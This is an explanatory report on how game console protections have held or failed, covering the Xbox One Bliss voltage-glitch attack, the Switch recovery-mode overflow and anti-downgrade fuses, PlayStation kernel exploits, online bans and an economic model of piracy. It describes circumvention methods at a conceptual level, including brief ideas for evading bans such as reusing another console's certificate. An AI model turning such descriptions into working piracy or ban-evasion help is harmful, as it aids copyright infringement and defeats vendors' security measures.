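Two hackers, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt, tested this in July 2024 with an exploit called Collateral Damage. It used a bug in the kernel of the app compartment and also worked on the Xbox One's successors, the Series X and Series S. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the exploit's developers did not consider it a jailbreak. Microsoft's developer mode already let owners run their own programs in this compartment, and the exploit did not let them play copied games. Microsoft fixed the kernel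 bug with an update and removed from its store the app that the exploit used to get in.

Other researchers copied games off the console. According to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024), they started from the action game *Warhammer: Vermintide 2*, which could run an owner's code from a saved game. From inside it, they opened other games and copied their decrypted contents. The console decrypted these games just as it would for play, so the researchers did not break any encryption. When an update blocked their first method, they had a second within about a month.

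Owners of the first Xbox had broken in through *MechAssault* in a similar way and gained control of the whole machine. On the Xbox One, the attackers remained in the games compartment and could not alter the system that supervised it.

They still obtained something that Microsoft wanted to protect. A commenter on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, recalls that friends then got the Xbox One edition of *Minecraft* running on a PC. Whether the console held for twelve years therefore depends on what counts as a break. Some of its games had been extracted in less than eleven years. But Brandt did not regard the 2024 exploit as a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the operating system that controls the hardware.

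### The code Microsoft could not update

Microsoft could repair the 2024 kernel bug within weeks because the faulty code was on the hard disk. The hypervisor and almost every other program in the start-up chain are also on the disk and can be repaired in the same way. The exception is the boot ROM, which Microsoft cannot repair, so a hacker who finds a mistake there can take as long as they like to exploit it.

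Microsoft therefore kept the boot ROM simple. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts it at about 19 kilobytes of code, nearly forty times what Microsoft had for the first Xbox, where a proper signature check did not fit. The Xbox One's boot ROM checks two signatures on the next loader, each of a different mathematical type, so a flaw in one method would not be enough to get a forged loader accepted.

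A viewer who summarized the 2026 talk in Hacker News' *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* adds that Microsoft wrote the boot ROM code itself instead of using code from the chip's supplier. The code never leaked, so somebody had to photograph the chip with an electron microscope and work out each bit from the pictures. According to the viewer, reading the code helped little because it contained no bugs.

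But correct code can still fail if somebody disturbs the chip while it runs, as the reset glitch on the Xbox 360 had shown. Microsoft knew this and made glitching difficult in several ways:

- The boot ROM contains delays of random length. An attacker who wants to disturb a particular instruction does not know exactly when the processor will reach it.
- Microsoft disabled the status signals that normally report how far a console has got in starting up. On the outside, there was very little left to measure.
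- The processor keeps a running calculation over the steps it has carried out. If it skips one, the result is wrong and the console can stop.
- Parts of the boot ROM run with restricted access to memory. If a glitch disrupts one of these parts, the attacker does not automatically control the rest.

The boot ROM was supposed to notice glitches and limit the damage from any it missed.

### Two glitches in the same start-up

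Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed in March 2026 that this was not quite enough. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called his attack, Bliss, "an impressive feat". It briefly disturbs the power to the chip twice during one start-up. The first disturbance stops the processor from turning on the memory protection that would separate the parts of the boot ROM. The second diverts the processor to data supplied by the attacker, which it runs as a program.

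This happens before the boot ROM has checked the next loader. Gaasedelen could therefore decrypt every later stage and skip its signature checks, without forging a signature or finding a bug in Microsoft's code. The compartments did not help, because he now controlled the programs that set them up.

The hard part was finding the right moments. Gaasedelen inferred what the chip was doing from its power consumption and a few faint electrical signals that Microsoft had not been able to remove. He then had equipment restart the console repeatedly, with small changes each time. Semiconductor Engineering puts the number of restarts at about 100,000 to several million. At one second each, a million restarts would take about eleven and a half days.

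Even with the right settings, each disturbance works only about one time in a hundred. Both have to work in the same start-up, so the chance is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

On the Xbox One, an attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with about ten on the Xbox 360, where one glitch in four succeeded. If the Xbox One attack had required one glitch instead of two, about 300 attempts would have given the same chance. The restricted access inside the boot ROM therefore made success roughly a hundred times rarer, though it did not prevent the attack. It also made the right settings much harder to find, because an attacker who gets one glitch right may see no sign of it until the other works too.

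Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles with an update, but Pure Xbox reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and X. According to a commenter on Hacker News, Microsoft had said that it added further protection against glitching to later versions. Gaasedelen demonstrated his attack only on the oldest version, so nobody has shown that the later ones would withstand a similar effort.

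### Few signs of a modchip

Gaasedelen's work alone does not show whether Microsoft met its $600 target, because that depends on what later owners would have to spend. He needed a lot of time and had to build his own measuring equipment, but anyone repeating his work already knows which moments to look for.

TechSpot mentioned speculation that somebody might turn Bliss into a modchip that places the disturbances automatically. The viewer who summarised the talk thought this was possible, but that a console with such a modchip could take a while to start. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* expected the attack to help researchers more than pirates. Researchers can use it to study the console's software and preserve games that may otherwise become unplayable when Microsoft closes its servers.

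One attempt to reproduce the attack shows how much work remains even for someone who has seen the talk. In *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, Torus describes working on it more or less continuously after the recording came out in March. Gaasedelen had presented three disturbances, two used in the attack and an earlier one that mainly showed the chip could be glitched. Torus succeeded with the earlier one, then took a break. Torus is an experienced hobbyist and had help from others, but the result is still far from a product that an ordinary owner could buy. Torus's account gives no indication that Bliss has led to piracy.

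### The Switch's recovery mode

Nintendo's Switch had a different boot ROM problem. Its main Nvidia chip has a recovery mode that lets a factory or repair centre load software over USB onto a console that no longer starts. The boot ROM handles the incoming data before verifying any signature. One routine did not properly check how much data it was about to copy, so an owner could overflow a buffer and run his own code on the processor.

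Hackers published the bug in Nintendo's console in 2018. An owner could use it without opening the console, and it worked reliably because a processor running faulty code makes the same mistake every time. Nintendo could fix it only by putting corrected chips into new consoles, so consoles made before the change stayed vulnerable.

The rest of the Switch's software seems to have been very good. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News writes that hackers found many bugs in its web browser code but could do nothing useful with them, because the kernel is tiny and offers almost nothing to attack. This did not help once the boot ROM had failed, because the owner's program ran before the kernel started and could load an altered kernel.

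Trent's talk *The Power of Physical Access* (2019) used the Switch as its main example of why console protections fail. Less than two years after the launch, owners with little or no funding had developed what the talk's abstract calls "devastating capabilities". Trent concluded that such protections will always fail against someone who has the device in hand. That same year, Chen described an Xbox One that had already lasted almost six years. Gaasedelen has since proved Trent right about the 2013 Xbox One, but only after Microsoft had earned its money from the console, whereas the Switch was broken in its second year on sale.

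The boot ROMs of the Switch and the Xbox One are about equally beyond repair, but unrepairable flaws are not always equally harmful. Nintendo's mistake let owners easily repeat the Switch break over a USB connection. Breaking the Xbox One took months of expert work and has so far remained a very difficult experiment for researchers.

### PlayStation software bugs

The PlayStation 4 came out in the same month as the Xbox One and also had an AMD chip with a separate security processor. But by 2018 hackers had published exploits for certain versions of its software, and owners with those versions could play copied games. Chen's 2019 abstract overstates the PlayStation 4's security by listing it with the Xbox One as a console that nobody had cracked for piracy.

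Specter and ChendoChap, who study PlayStation security, explain the weakness in Help Net Security's *Inside console security*. Most of the console's protection depended on the kernel, which also sent the security processor its requests. An attacker who controlled the kernel could change how the two communicated. He could then run his own code and study most of the system, even though the security processor still worked as designed. The same weakness had existed in DirecTV's decryption circuit.

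Unlike Nintendo with the Switch, Sony could fix each bug with an update. Owners who wanted to use an exploit had to keep the old software, and eventually they could not play new games that required a later version. Each time, Sony lost control of some consoles, but not of every console of that model at once.

For the PlayStation 5, released in 2020, Sony added a hypervisor that blocks changes to the kernel's code, even by an attacker who controls the kernel. The processor also has what AMD calls execute-only memory. On most machines, a program that can run a piece of code can also read it, but on the PlayStation 5 an attempt to read protected code causes a crash. This makes it harder for hackers to copy the kernel and search it for more bugs, as fail0verflow had done with Sony's loaders on the PlayStation 3.

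A console maker can make another improvement because it chooses all the parts. A PC has to accept many kinds of expansion cards, some of which need wide access to memory. Specter and ChendoChap point out that Sony can restrict each component of the PlayStation 5 to the memory it needs. An owner then has less to gain by attaching his own device.

Hackers have nonetheless broken into certain versions of the PlayStation 5's software too. Because of the extra layers, they usually need to exploit several bugs in sequence, and Sony can block the attack by fixing any one of them.

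A leaked boot key would be harder to deal with. Around the start of 2026, unconfirmed reports claimed that keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM had become public. If the reports are right and these keys decrypt the first loader, anyone can read that loader and search it for mistakes. Sony could not change the keys in consoles it had already sold. But a decryption key does not let anyone sign a loader, so the leak alone would not let hackers run their own code on the console. They would still have to find a bug, and if it was in the loader, Sony could fix it with an update if it found out in time.

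### Paired processors in the Switch 2

Nintendo's Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025. Most public information about its defences comes from comments by people who follow console hacking, and neither Nintendo nor Nvidia has confirmed them. One Hacker News commenter writes that the console's security processors work in lockstep, meaning that two processors carry out the same instructions and the chip stops if their results differ.

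This makes glitching much harder. An attacker would have to cause the same error in both processors, because different errors would reveal the attack. Another commenter suggests running one processor slightly behind the other, so that a single disturbance would hit them at different points in the program and be even less likely to affect both in the same way.

Lockstep would not have caught the bug in the first Switch, though, because both processors would have copied too much data and reached the same wrong result. To prevent such bugs, Nvidia has reportedly removed the old recovery mode and written the new recovery software in SPARK, a programming language that lets engineers prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. Such a proof covers only the properties the engineers thought to specify.

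The commenter who describes this also claims that the Switch 2's kernel has no security bugs, and predicts that nobody will have cracked the console by 2035. Another commenter suspects that Nvidia has made mistakes somewhere. The Switch 2 has been out for only a little over a year, which is too short to show who is right, since hackers took more than ten years to copy games off the Xbox One.

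## How do console makers use updates, detection and online bans?

Nintendo could not fix the boot ROM bug in the Switches it had already sold, but it still controlled the software updates, the online service and the design of new consoles. Microsoft and Sony have used the same means against owners who broke into their machines. Console makers have an advantage over pay-TV operators because a console sends information back when it goes online. DirecTV could send a destructive signal to every receiver but learnt almost nothing in return.

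### Updates and one-time fuses

PlayStation 4 owners who kept old system software to preserve a useful bug eventually had to go without new games, which require newer software and often include the update on the disc. Makers also require the newest system software for online play. Prado thinks that, for owners who value online play, losing Sony's network outweighs any benefit of running unapproved software.

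An owner could try to get round this by installing the update for a new game, then going back to the old software. A signature check alone does not prevent this, because the maker's signature on the old version is still valid. The Switch prevents it with one-time fuses in its main chip that count the updates, as Qyriad explains in a list of answers about the console. Replacing a blown fuse would be far too expensive to be practical, according to jonlu.ca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* (2018).

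Each version of the system software corresponds to a certain number of burnt fuses. According to *Fuses*, a page on the hobbyist wiki SwitchBrew, the first program to run after the boot ROM compares this number with the number of fuses already burnt. If they match, the console starts. If too few fuses are burnt, the program burns the missing ones and restarts the console. If too many are burnt, the console must have run newer software before, and the program stops.

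The following example uses the fuse counts listed by sthetix, in *FuseCheck*, a program with which owners can check their consoles:

| Software on the console | Fuses it expects | Fuses already burnt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0, as bought | 6 | 6 | Starts |
| Update to 6.2.0 | 8 | 6 | Burns two fuses and restarts |
| Update to 8.0.1 | 9 | 8 | Burns one fuse and restarts |
| Back to 7.0.0 | 9 | 9 | Starts |
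| Back to 6.2.0 | 8 | 9 | Does not start |
| Update to 21.0.1 | 22 | 9 | Burns thirteen fuses and restarts |

The owner can return from 8.0.1 to 7.0.0 because Nintendo did not require another fuse between the two. If version 8.0.0 had fixed a serious bug, the owner could bring the bug back by downgrading. Nintendo therefore has to use up a fuse whenever it wants a fix to be permanent. The chip has room for 32 fuses by jonlu.ca's count, so ten remained after version 21.

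An owner cannot pass off old software as new by changing its version number, because the number is in the signed part of the program and changing it would invalidate the signature. NVIDIA, which made the Switch's chip, describes this general method in its technical documentation.

The fuse check is a program, though, so it only helps if it runs. On early Switches, the boot ROM bug gives the owner control before the check runs, and owners can use this to bypass it, according to a note added to jonlu.ca in 2020. The fuses that Microsoft had been burning since 2007 failed to stop the reset glitch on the Xbox 360 for a similar reason.

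### Corrected chips in new consoles

Nintendo fixed the boot ROM bug in Switches it had not yet built, without needing a new chip. According to SwitchBrew, the factory can burn small corrections into some of the chip's fuses, and these replace parts of the boot ROM's code when the console starts. In the first batch of revised consoles, Nintendo apparently avoided the bug by having the recovery mode use a different USB controller. In the second, it used one of the corrections to limit how much data a USB request could copy. Later consoles had a revised chip. Owners of older Switches could get the fix only by sending their consoles in for repair.

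Buyers could not tell a corrected Switch from an old one by looking at it. Consoles bought after about August 2018 were probably safe from the bug, and owners who wanted to know looked up their serial number in lists compiled by hobbyists or tried the exploit. By jonlu.ca's estimate, about 15 million vulnerable consoles were already in use. Nintendo has now sold more than 150 million Switches, so roughly nine in ten do not have the bug. Nintendo was lucky that hackers broke the boot ROM so early. If they had published the same bug in 2022, the revision would have come too late for most of the consoles.

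Owners eventually got around the signature checks on the revised consoles too. Sthetix's program works on both the original chip and the later one, and it cannot run on a Switch that enforces Nintendo's signatures. But owners of later consoles generally had to fit a modchip, while the original bug required no hardware changes.

### How Nintendo recognises a copied game

In January 2018 the hacking group Team Xecuter announced that it could make any Switch play copied games, whatever updates Nintendo released. Its product went on sale on 18 June, according to CGMagazine (2018). At about the same time a hacker known as SciresM worked out what a Switch sends to Nintendo when its owner plays online. He warned people that Nintendo could recognise copied games there and ban the console. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* summarises the procedure:

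1. The console identifies itself with a certificate, a digital identity document that the factory stored in a protected part of the processor. Every console has a different one. If Nintendo accepts it, the console receives a temporary pass.
2. Nintendo checks the player's account.
3. The console asks for another pass for the particular game. If the game is on a cartridge, the console sends the cartridge's own certificate. If the owner downloaded it, the console sends a ticket that Nintendo signed when it sold the game.

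For a downloaded game, the server only has to compare the ticket with the console's certificate. The ticket contains the numbers of the console and the account that bought the game. If somebody copies the game and its ticket to another console, the console number in the ticket will not match the one in the certificate. They cannot make a new ticket without Nintendo's signing key, and altering the console's software does not help because the comparison takes place on Nintendo's server.

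Tsai, in *Nintendo’s Method for Detecting Online Switch Piracy*, quotes SciresM's conclusion that Nintendo "perfectly prevents online piracy" of downloaded games. The headline of GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch* omits the word "online", which matters because copied games still work on a Switch that stays offline.

Cartridges are harder to check because people lend and sell them. If a cartridge's certificate appears on two consoles a few days apart, the first owner may simply have sold the game. If both consoles present the certificate at the same time, at least one of them is using a copy. A certificate that pirates publish with a game may turn up on thousands of consoles at once. SciresM thought that Nintendo should be able to detect such sharing fairly easily, although he could see only what the console sent and not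 how Nintendo used it. CGMagazine soon reported that Nintendo was blocking the certificates of copied cartridges, in some cases instead of banning the console.

On its previous handheld, the 3DS, Nintendo could not tell which console had sent a request, and pirates could use identifying data from one game's cartridge with a different game. The Switch's separate certificates solved both problems.

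A certificate proves which console is contacting the server, but not whether somebody has altered its software. To check the software, the maker can use attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can verify. A simpler method is to send the console a test. Xbox Live's terms in 2009, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, allowed Microsoft to send programs to a console to find unauthorised modifications. The server can then compare the results with those from an unaltered console. A modified disc drive, for instance, might respond correctly but slightly too slowly.

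An owner who controls a console's software can try to make it answer the maker's checks as an unaltered console would. A DirecTV hacker reportedly did something similar by running a card's program on a PC. A maker can make this harder by having the answers come from a part of the console that the owner does not control. Specter and ChendoChap told Help Net Security that a good part of what the PlayStation's security processors do is keep hacked consoles off Sony's network.

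### The Xbox Live bans of November 2009

Microsoft warned Xbox 360 owners in November 2008 that it would permanently exclude modified consoles from Xbox Live, its online service. A year later it confirmed that it had banned "a small percentage" of the service's more than 20 million members, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009), but it refused to give a number. The trade magazine MCV reported estimates of between 600,000 and one million, and said Microsoft carried out such bans every November. Kotaku traced the higher figure to the magazine InformationWeek, and EFF reported that Microsoft rejected that figure.

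The estimates amount to 3% and 5% of 20 million, and Microsoft could have called either one a small percentage. EFF thought the number was large because so many banned consoles appeared for sale on eBay and Craigslist. Those listings are weak evidence of the total, but they show that an owner could pass the loss on to a buyer who did not know about the ban, since the ban applied to the console.

Banned consoles still worked offline, as CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Xbox Live Users* reported, so owners could keep playing copied games alone. They lost online play when they valued it most, because *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, one of the year's most popular online games, had come out the same week.

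The law firm Abington proposed a class action over the timing of Microsoft's bans. It suggested that Microsoft had conveniently waited until people had bought the new games, and would have sold fewer if it had acted earlier. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009), a law-review blog post, doubted that the firm believed its own argument, but estimated that $30 to $50 million might be at stake, the price of one game for each banned console. Microsoft could choose when to ban consoles, as DirecTV could when it disabled pirate cards a week before the Super Bowl. The Escapist's *Microsoft “Unapologetic” For Sweeping Xbox Live Bans* reported that Microsoft defended the bans as important to the whole industry.

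### The Switch 2 and the MIG cartridge

In May 2025, shortly before the Switch 2 went on sale, Nintendo changed its user agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that Nintendo now claims the right to make a console unusable remotely if its owner modifies it or plays pirated games. This goes further than an online ban, because the owner would lose even single-player games.

Nintendo has banned consoles from its online services, but it does not seem to have used this power in the cases that owners have described. A banned Switch 2 cannot download games or updates, or use online play and voice chat, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault*. It also cannot install games from Game-Key Cards, which are cartridges that contain only permission to download a game. Tom's Hardware explained that ordinary cartridges still work, and that some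 games the owner has already downloaded may work too. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* reported that neither a factory reset nor signing in with another account lifts the ban.

The first large group of bans came in June 2025 and affected users of the MIG cartridge, which holds copies of original Switch games on a memory card. On the first Switch, people who used it to play copies of their own games generally had no trouble, because each copy kept the certificate of its original cartridge and looked like that cartridge to Nintendo. On the Switch 2, inserting a MIG cartridge and trying to load a game could lead to a ban, according to Android Authority. Nintendo could apparently now recognise the device itself and no longer had to wait for two people to use the same certificate.

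Hackers had not broken the Switch 2 itself by September 2026 (Parreno, 2026, *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?*). The MIG cartridge can only imitate a cartridge for the older console. Detection is much easier for Nintendo while the software that reports to its servers is still Nintendo's own. If hackers had fully broken the console, they could try to remove the reporting.

### Innocent owners

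Duplicate certificates show that somebody has copied a game, but not who did it. A dishonest seller can copy a cartridge, sell the original and keep playing the copy, leaving the buyer with a genuine game whose certificate is in use on two consoles. When Nintendo blocked the certificates of copied cartridges in 2018, GameRevolution pointed out that this could affect people who had bought the originals second-hand. They might lose online play for that game, whereas a console ban would block online play for all their games.

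One Switch 2 owner bought four used games through Facebook Marketplace in 2025 and found his console banned after he installed updates for them. Nintendo's support staff confirmed that the games had been cloned, according to CGMagazine's *Nintendo Switch 2 Console Gets Banned For Unknowingly Using “Copied” Games*. He sent photographs of the cartridges and the original ad, and Nintendo lifted the ban within hours. He called the process "fast, painless". Other users warned that appeals do not always succeed, Tom's Hardware reported. Their cases are hard to judge from outside, since somebody who had used a MIG cartridge would also have reason to deny it.

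The buyer of a used console has even less evidence for contesting a ban. Android Authority described a man who saved $50 on a second-hand Switch 2 and saw the ban message while setting it up at home. He could prove that he had bought the console, but the ban may have been correct when Nintendo imposed it.

In September 2026 Nintendo imposed online bans on Switch 2 owners who had bought their consoles and games new. Reports began on 5 September and came from Japan, Indonesia, China, Europe and the United States. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* (2026) describes a man in Japan who had bought his console and games from a large electronics chain two days earlier, and whom a support agent told that illegal software was to blame. Many of the consoles worked online again within about two days, and several owners said that support staff had attributed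 the bans to a server error.

Edwards (2026) reported in *Switch 2 Owners Are Getting Banned, and Nintendo Isn’t Saying Why* that Nintendo had made no public statement by 7 September, so the cause and the number of consoles affected are uncertain. At least 150 people had complained on one Chinese social network alone. Nintendo's support page for the message, *Error Codes*, describes the ban as permanent and the result of a breach of the user agreement, but these owners had not breached the agreement and their bans were not permanent.

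Even a very accurate check can lead to bans for many innocent people when a maker applies it to millions of consoles. If Microsoft's test in 2009 had mistaken only one in 10,000 unmodified consoles for a modified one, and each of Xbox Live's 20 million members had one console, Microsoft would have wrongly banned about 2,000 people. A maker can reduce this number by requiring more evidence before a ban, but it will then miss more modified consoles.

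### When a ban has little effect

An online ban does not affect an owner who never takes the console online. This limits the effect of bans most for games that people play alone. An owner can also keep one console for copied games and another for playing online, although he then has to buy a second console.

Owners who do go online can try to avoid detection. A modified Switch with games that its owner has bought will present valid tickets, so Nintendo would need some other sign of the modification to ban it. A banned owner might extract the certificate from another console and use it on his own. The server would accept the certificate at first, but it could detect the copy if both consoles were online at once.

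The threat of a ban also ends when the service does. Microsoft closed Xbox Live for the original Xbox in April 2010, and Nintendo ended online play for the 3DS and Wii U in April 2024. After that, owners had no official online play left to lose. The closures cut off honest owners just as a ban would have, and they made modified software more attractive, because hobbyists could use it to connect the consoles to replacement servers. The makers could accept this because they no longer earned much from these consoles.

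### Prosecuting the sellers

Makers also go after the people who sell the tools. Nintendo's *Circumvention Devices* states that importing or selling modchips and game copiers is illegal, and that civil and criminal courts around the world have confirmed this. In 2020 American prosecutors charged three men as leaders of Team Xecuter. One of them, a Canadian, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty the following year, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million in a separate civil case.

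The case shut down a business that had made modification easy for people with little technical knowledge, but it could not fix the bug, and free software for modified Switches remained available. Prosecution works best against breaks that need a product, such as a modchip, because somebody has to manufacture and ship it.

American owners have won a few exceptions to the law against bypassing copy protection. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to permit. In 2012 the Librarian refused a request to let console owners run software of their choice. In 2015 the Librarian allowed players to alter games that would no longer start because the publisher had closed a server, and allowed libraries and museums to modify consoles to preserve such games. Since 2021 owners may also bypass a console's protection to repair or replace its disc drive, if they restore the protection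 afterwards. The exceptions don't allow anyone to sell the tools for this work, so an owner who lacks the skill to do it may gain little.

### Who controls a console after the sale?

Microsoft and Nintendo argue that an online service belongs to the company that runs it. Players agree to the terms, modified consoles make it easier to cheat against other people, and a banned owner keeps the machine he paid for. This is a reasonable defence of the 2009 bans, which Microsoft had announced well in advance. EFF replied that companies write the terms as they please and act as "judge, jury and executioner" in enforcing them. Microsoft's terms, for example, gave it sole discretion over the service.

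EFF's objection is stronger now, because owners also depend on the service to download games they have already bought. The makers could meet much of the objection by letting a banned console download these games and receive updates while still excluding it from online play. A clear way to appeal would also help, and Nintendo can review a case within hours, as it did for the man with the four used cartridges.

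Some owners object to the fuses as well. Jonlu.ca calls them worrisome because each major update permanently changes a device that somebody else owns, and the owner cannot go back if he dislikes the new version. The makers can answer that an update he could undo would not protect anything, since he could reinstall the bug. They cannot easily let him restore an older version he prefers without also letting him restore its bugs. A maker could, however, promise that its updates will not remove features, unlike the update Sony used to take Linux away from PlayStation 3 owners.

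People who write their own programs, repair consoles or preserve old games say that they are not pirates and should not have to defeat a lock to use their own property. Makers reply that the lock has to work the same way whatever the owner intends, and that people who want copied games soon use a break published for hobbyists. Both claims fit what happened to the first Xbox. The Xbox One's developer mode partly met the needs of hobby programmers. It does not help someone repairing a faulty disc drive, and a museum that wants to run the original games still needs access to the protected part of the console.

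## What decided how long a protection lasted?

BSkyB's series 09 card lasted about seven weeks, while the Xbox One's boot ROM lasted more than twelve years. One likely reason is that Microsoft's engineers did better work. Fewer people may also have wanted to break the Xbox One, and hobbyists had less reason to try because Microsoft let them run their own programs. These explanations are hard to test, partly because it is often unclear when a protection failed.

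### Launches and breaks

In the table below, a public break is a published method of getting past one of a system's main protections. A break is cheap and repeatable if many ordinary owners could use it to do something the maker wanted to prevent, such as watching channels they hadn't paid for, playing copied games or running their own programs.

Most of the console dates come from Prado and from Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), which lists how long hackers needed for each of about a dozen devices. The early DirecTV dates are rough. *DirecTV loses subscribers on purpose* (Mitchell, 2012) dates the launch to 1994. According to the Department of Justice, customs officers were seizing so many pirate cards at the Canadian border by September 1998 that they began their undercover operation.

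| System | Launch | First public break | First cheap repeatable break | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSkyB series 09 card | May 1994 | July 1994 | July 1994 | For a time; BSkyB replaced the card in October 1995 |
| DirecTV cards before the HU | 1994 | 1998 or earlier | 1998 or earlier | For a time |
| DirecTV HU card | Early 1999 | January 2001 or earlier | January 2001 or earlier | For a time; DirecTV began replacing it in April 2002 |
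| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 or earlier | Some flaws; others needed new chips |
| Xbox 360, copied games | 2005 | 2006 | 2006 | Not for long |
| Xbox 360, owners' programs | 2005 | February 2007 | About 2009 | Yes, until the reset glitch of 2011 |
| Wii | 2006 | Within about a month | Within about a month | No, despite several attempts |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | August 2010 | The USB bug, but not the exposed signing keys |
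| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | 2018 or earlier | 2018 or earlier | Yes |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | July 2024 | None known | The 2024 bug, but not the boot ROM break of 2026 |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 | 2018 | No, only in new consoles |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | None known by September 2026 | None known | |

The Xbox 360's protection lasted about one year, six years or twenty years, depending on which break counts as the end. Hackers altered the disc drive, and from 2006 owners could play copied games. The reset glitch, which no update could repair, followed in 2011. Nobody published a method that worked without opening the console until 2025. Steil counts twelve months because he measures the time until hackers got past the hypervisor. That figure is partly an accident, because Microsoft did not introduce the bug the hackers used until about October 2006, roughly a year after the launch.

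How long a protection lasted also depends on when the count starts. The PlayStation 3 had been on sale for three years and nine months when owners could first buy PSJailbreak. But bushing and colleagues also give a figure of twelve months, counting from when Sony stopped supporting Linux.

The dates in the table are dates of publication, so each is the latest at which the protection can have failed, and somebody may have broken the device much earlier. *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, mentions that the people who found the Xbox 360's hypervisor bug worked with Microsoft on a fix before they published it in February 2007. Specialists broke two of BSkyB's later cards without publishing anything. A commenter on Hacker News points out that makers repair every bug they hear about, which gives hackers a reason to keep a good one to themselves, ideally until the console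 is no longer on sale.

### When a break pays for itself

A simple model helps to compare the explanations. Let F be the cost of finding the first break, m the cost of applying it to one device, v the value of a working break to one user, and N the number of devices whose owners want it. A pirate can charge each customer at most v and has to spend m, so the attack pays when

N·(v − m) > F.

If F is $1 million and v − m is $100, the pirate needs 10,000 customers. That is few compared with the 9 million cards EchoStar had to replace or the roughly 15 million Switches with the boot ROM bug. The Wii gives an idea of how many owners use a break. In 2010, when Nintendo had sold about 73 million of the consoles, bushing and colleagues reported that a million people used their Homebrew Channel, a free program for starting unapproved software. At that rate, 1.4%, a pirate would find 10,000 users among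 about 730,000 consoles, though fewer people would have paid for it.

Makers gain more from raising m, the pirate's cost per device, than from raising F, the cost of the first break. Making the first break ten times as expensive, at $10 million, only raises the number of customers a pirate needs to 100,000, which a popular console can still supply. But if m is greater than v, the amount a customer will pay, the pirate loses money on every device, however many customers there are. Microsoft's $600 target for the Xbox One was probably a target for m.

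The model makes piracy look like a safer investment than it is. Felix Domke, the German hacker whom Huang credits with the Xbox 360 attack, raises this in the comments on *Playstation 3 Hacking*. Spending a given sum does not guarantee a break, he argues, so who would invest without knowing the outcome? If the chance of success is p, the condition becomes

p·N·(v − m) > F,

and with a 10% chance the pirate in the example needs 100,000 customers. Competitors also copy a successful product. PSJailbreak soon had many clones, and hobbyists got its exploit to run on other devices, so the company that had developed it could not go on charging what the break was worth.

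Many of the people who broke these systems were not trying to make a profit. Kuhn and Huang, for instance, were students who spent little money on their attacks. If a hobbyist publishes a break, a pirate who uses it doesn't have to pay F and pays only to turn the break into a product.

### How long a pirate DirecTV card had to work

A pay-TV operator can reduce v by renewal, because a pirate card is only worth the television its owner can watch before the next countermeasure disables it. If the service is worth s dollars a month and a countermeasure strikes every T months, then v = s·T. A viewer who pays a price c for the card comes out ahead only if

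T > c/s.

The Department of Justice put the price of a pirate DirecTV card at $325 to $425 in 1999. Keough reports that a year or two later the editor of a trade magazine estimated the value of the service at $50 a month. DirecTV's *Audited Financial Statements* (2003) give revenue of $4,694 million for 2000, and the trade magazine TWICE reported 9.5 million subscribers at the end of that year, up 1.83 million from the beginning. DirecTV had an average of about 8.6 million subscribers that year, so it took in about $46 a month from each, which is close to the editor's estimate.

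If the service was worth $50 a month to a viewer, a pirate card paid for itself after 6.5 to 8.5 months. DirecTV had to permanently disable cards at least that often to make them a bad purchase for the average viewer. A card could be worth more to some viewers because it also opened the premium channels and pay-per-view. The top tenth of paying subscribers spent about $2,400 a year, or $200 a month, according to a DirecTV spokesman quoted by Keough. Other pirates would never have paid full price, and the service may have been worth only $20 a month to them.

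| Value of the service per month | A $325 card pays for itself after | A $425 card pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 16 months | 21 months |
| $50 | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| $200 | 1.6 months | 2.1 months |

DirecTV disabled most known pirate cards in July 1999 and did similar damage on Black Sunday, eighteen months later. Someone who bought a card for $425 just after the first attack and kept it working until the second got about $900 worth of television, at $50 a month. They may also have had to pay for repairs after smaller countermeasures in between.

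Once a viewer owned a card, he only had to decide whether to repair it after a countermeasure. At the repair prices of $150 to $300 that Keough reported, a countermeasure every three to six months would have been enough to make repairs pointless for the average viewer, if he had to pay someone to do them. People who could reprogram their own cards lost almost nothing, however often DirecTV issued countermeasures, and hackers reportedly adapted to many of its earlier updates within minutes.

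The person who found the break received only part of what viewers paid. The undercover customs website sold most of its cards to dealers and took in an average of $144 a card. A dealer who resold a card at the street price kept more than half of the money. The agents may have set their prices low to attract dealers, so the usual wholesale price could have been higher.

An estimated 500,000 people were stealing satellite television. If a pirate could earn $100 from each of only 100,000 of them, he could recover up to $10 million spent on breaking the chip. DirecTV could hardly rely on the chip alone to deter him, but it could shorten the time his product worked.

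### Better engineering

In the model, good engineering raises F, m or both. Steil sees a clear correlation in his list between the quality of a device's security and how long hackers needed to break it. The PSP, Sony's handheld console, lasted two months and the Xbox four. The more heavily protected Xbox 360 lasted twelve months.

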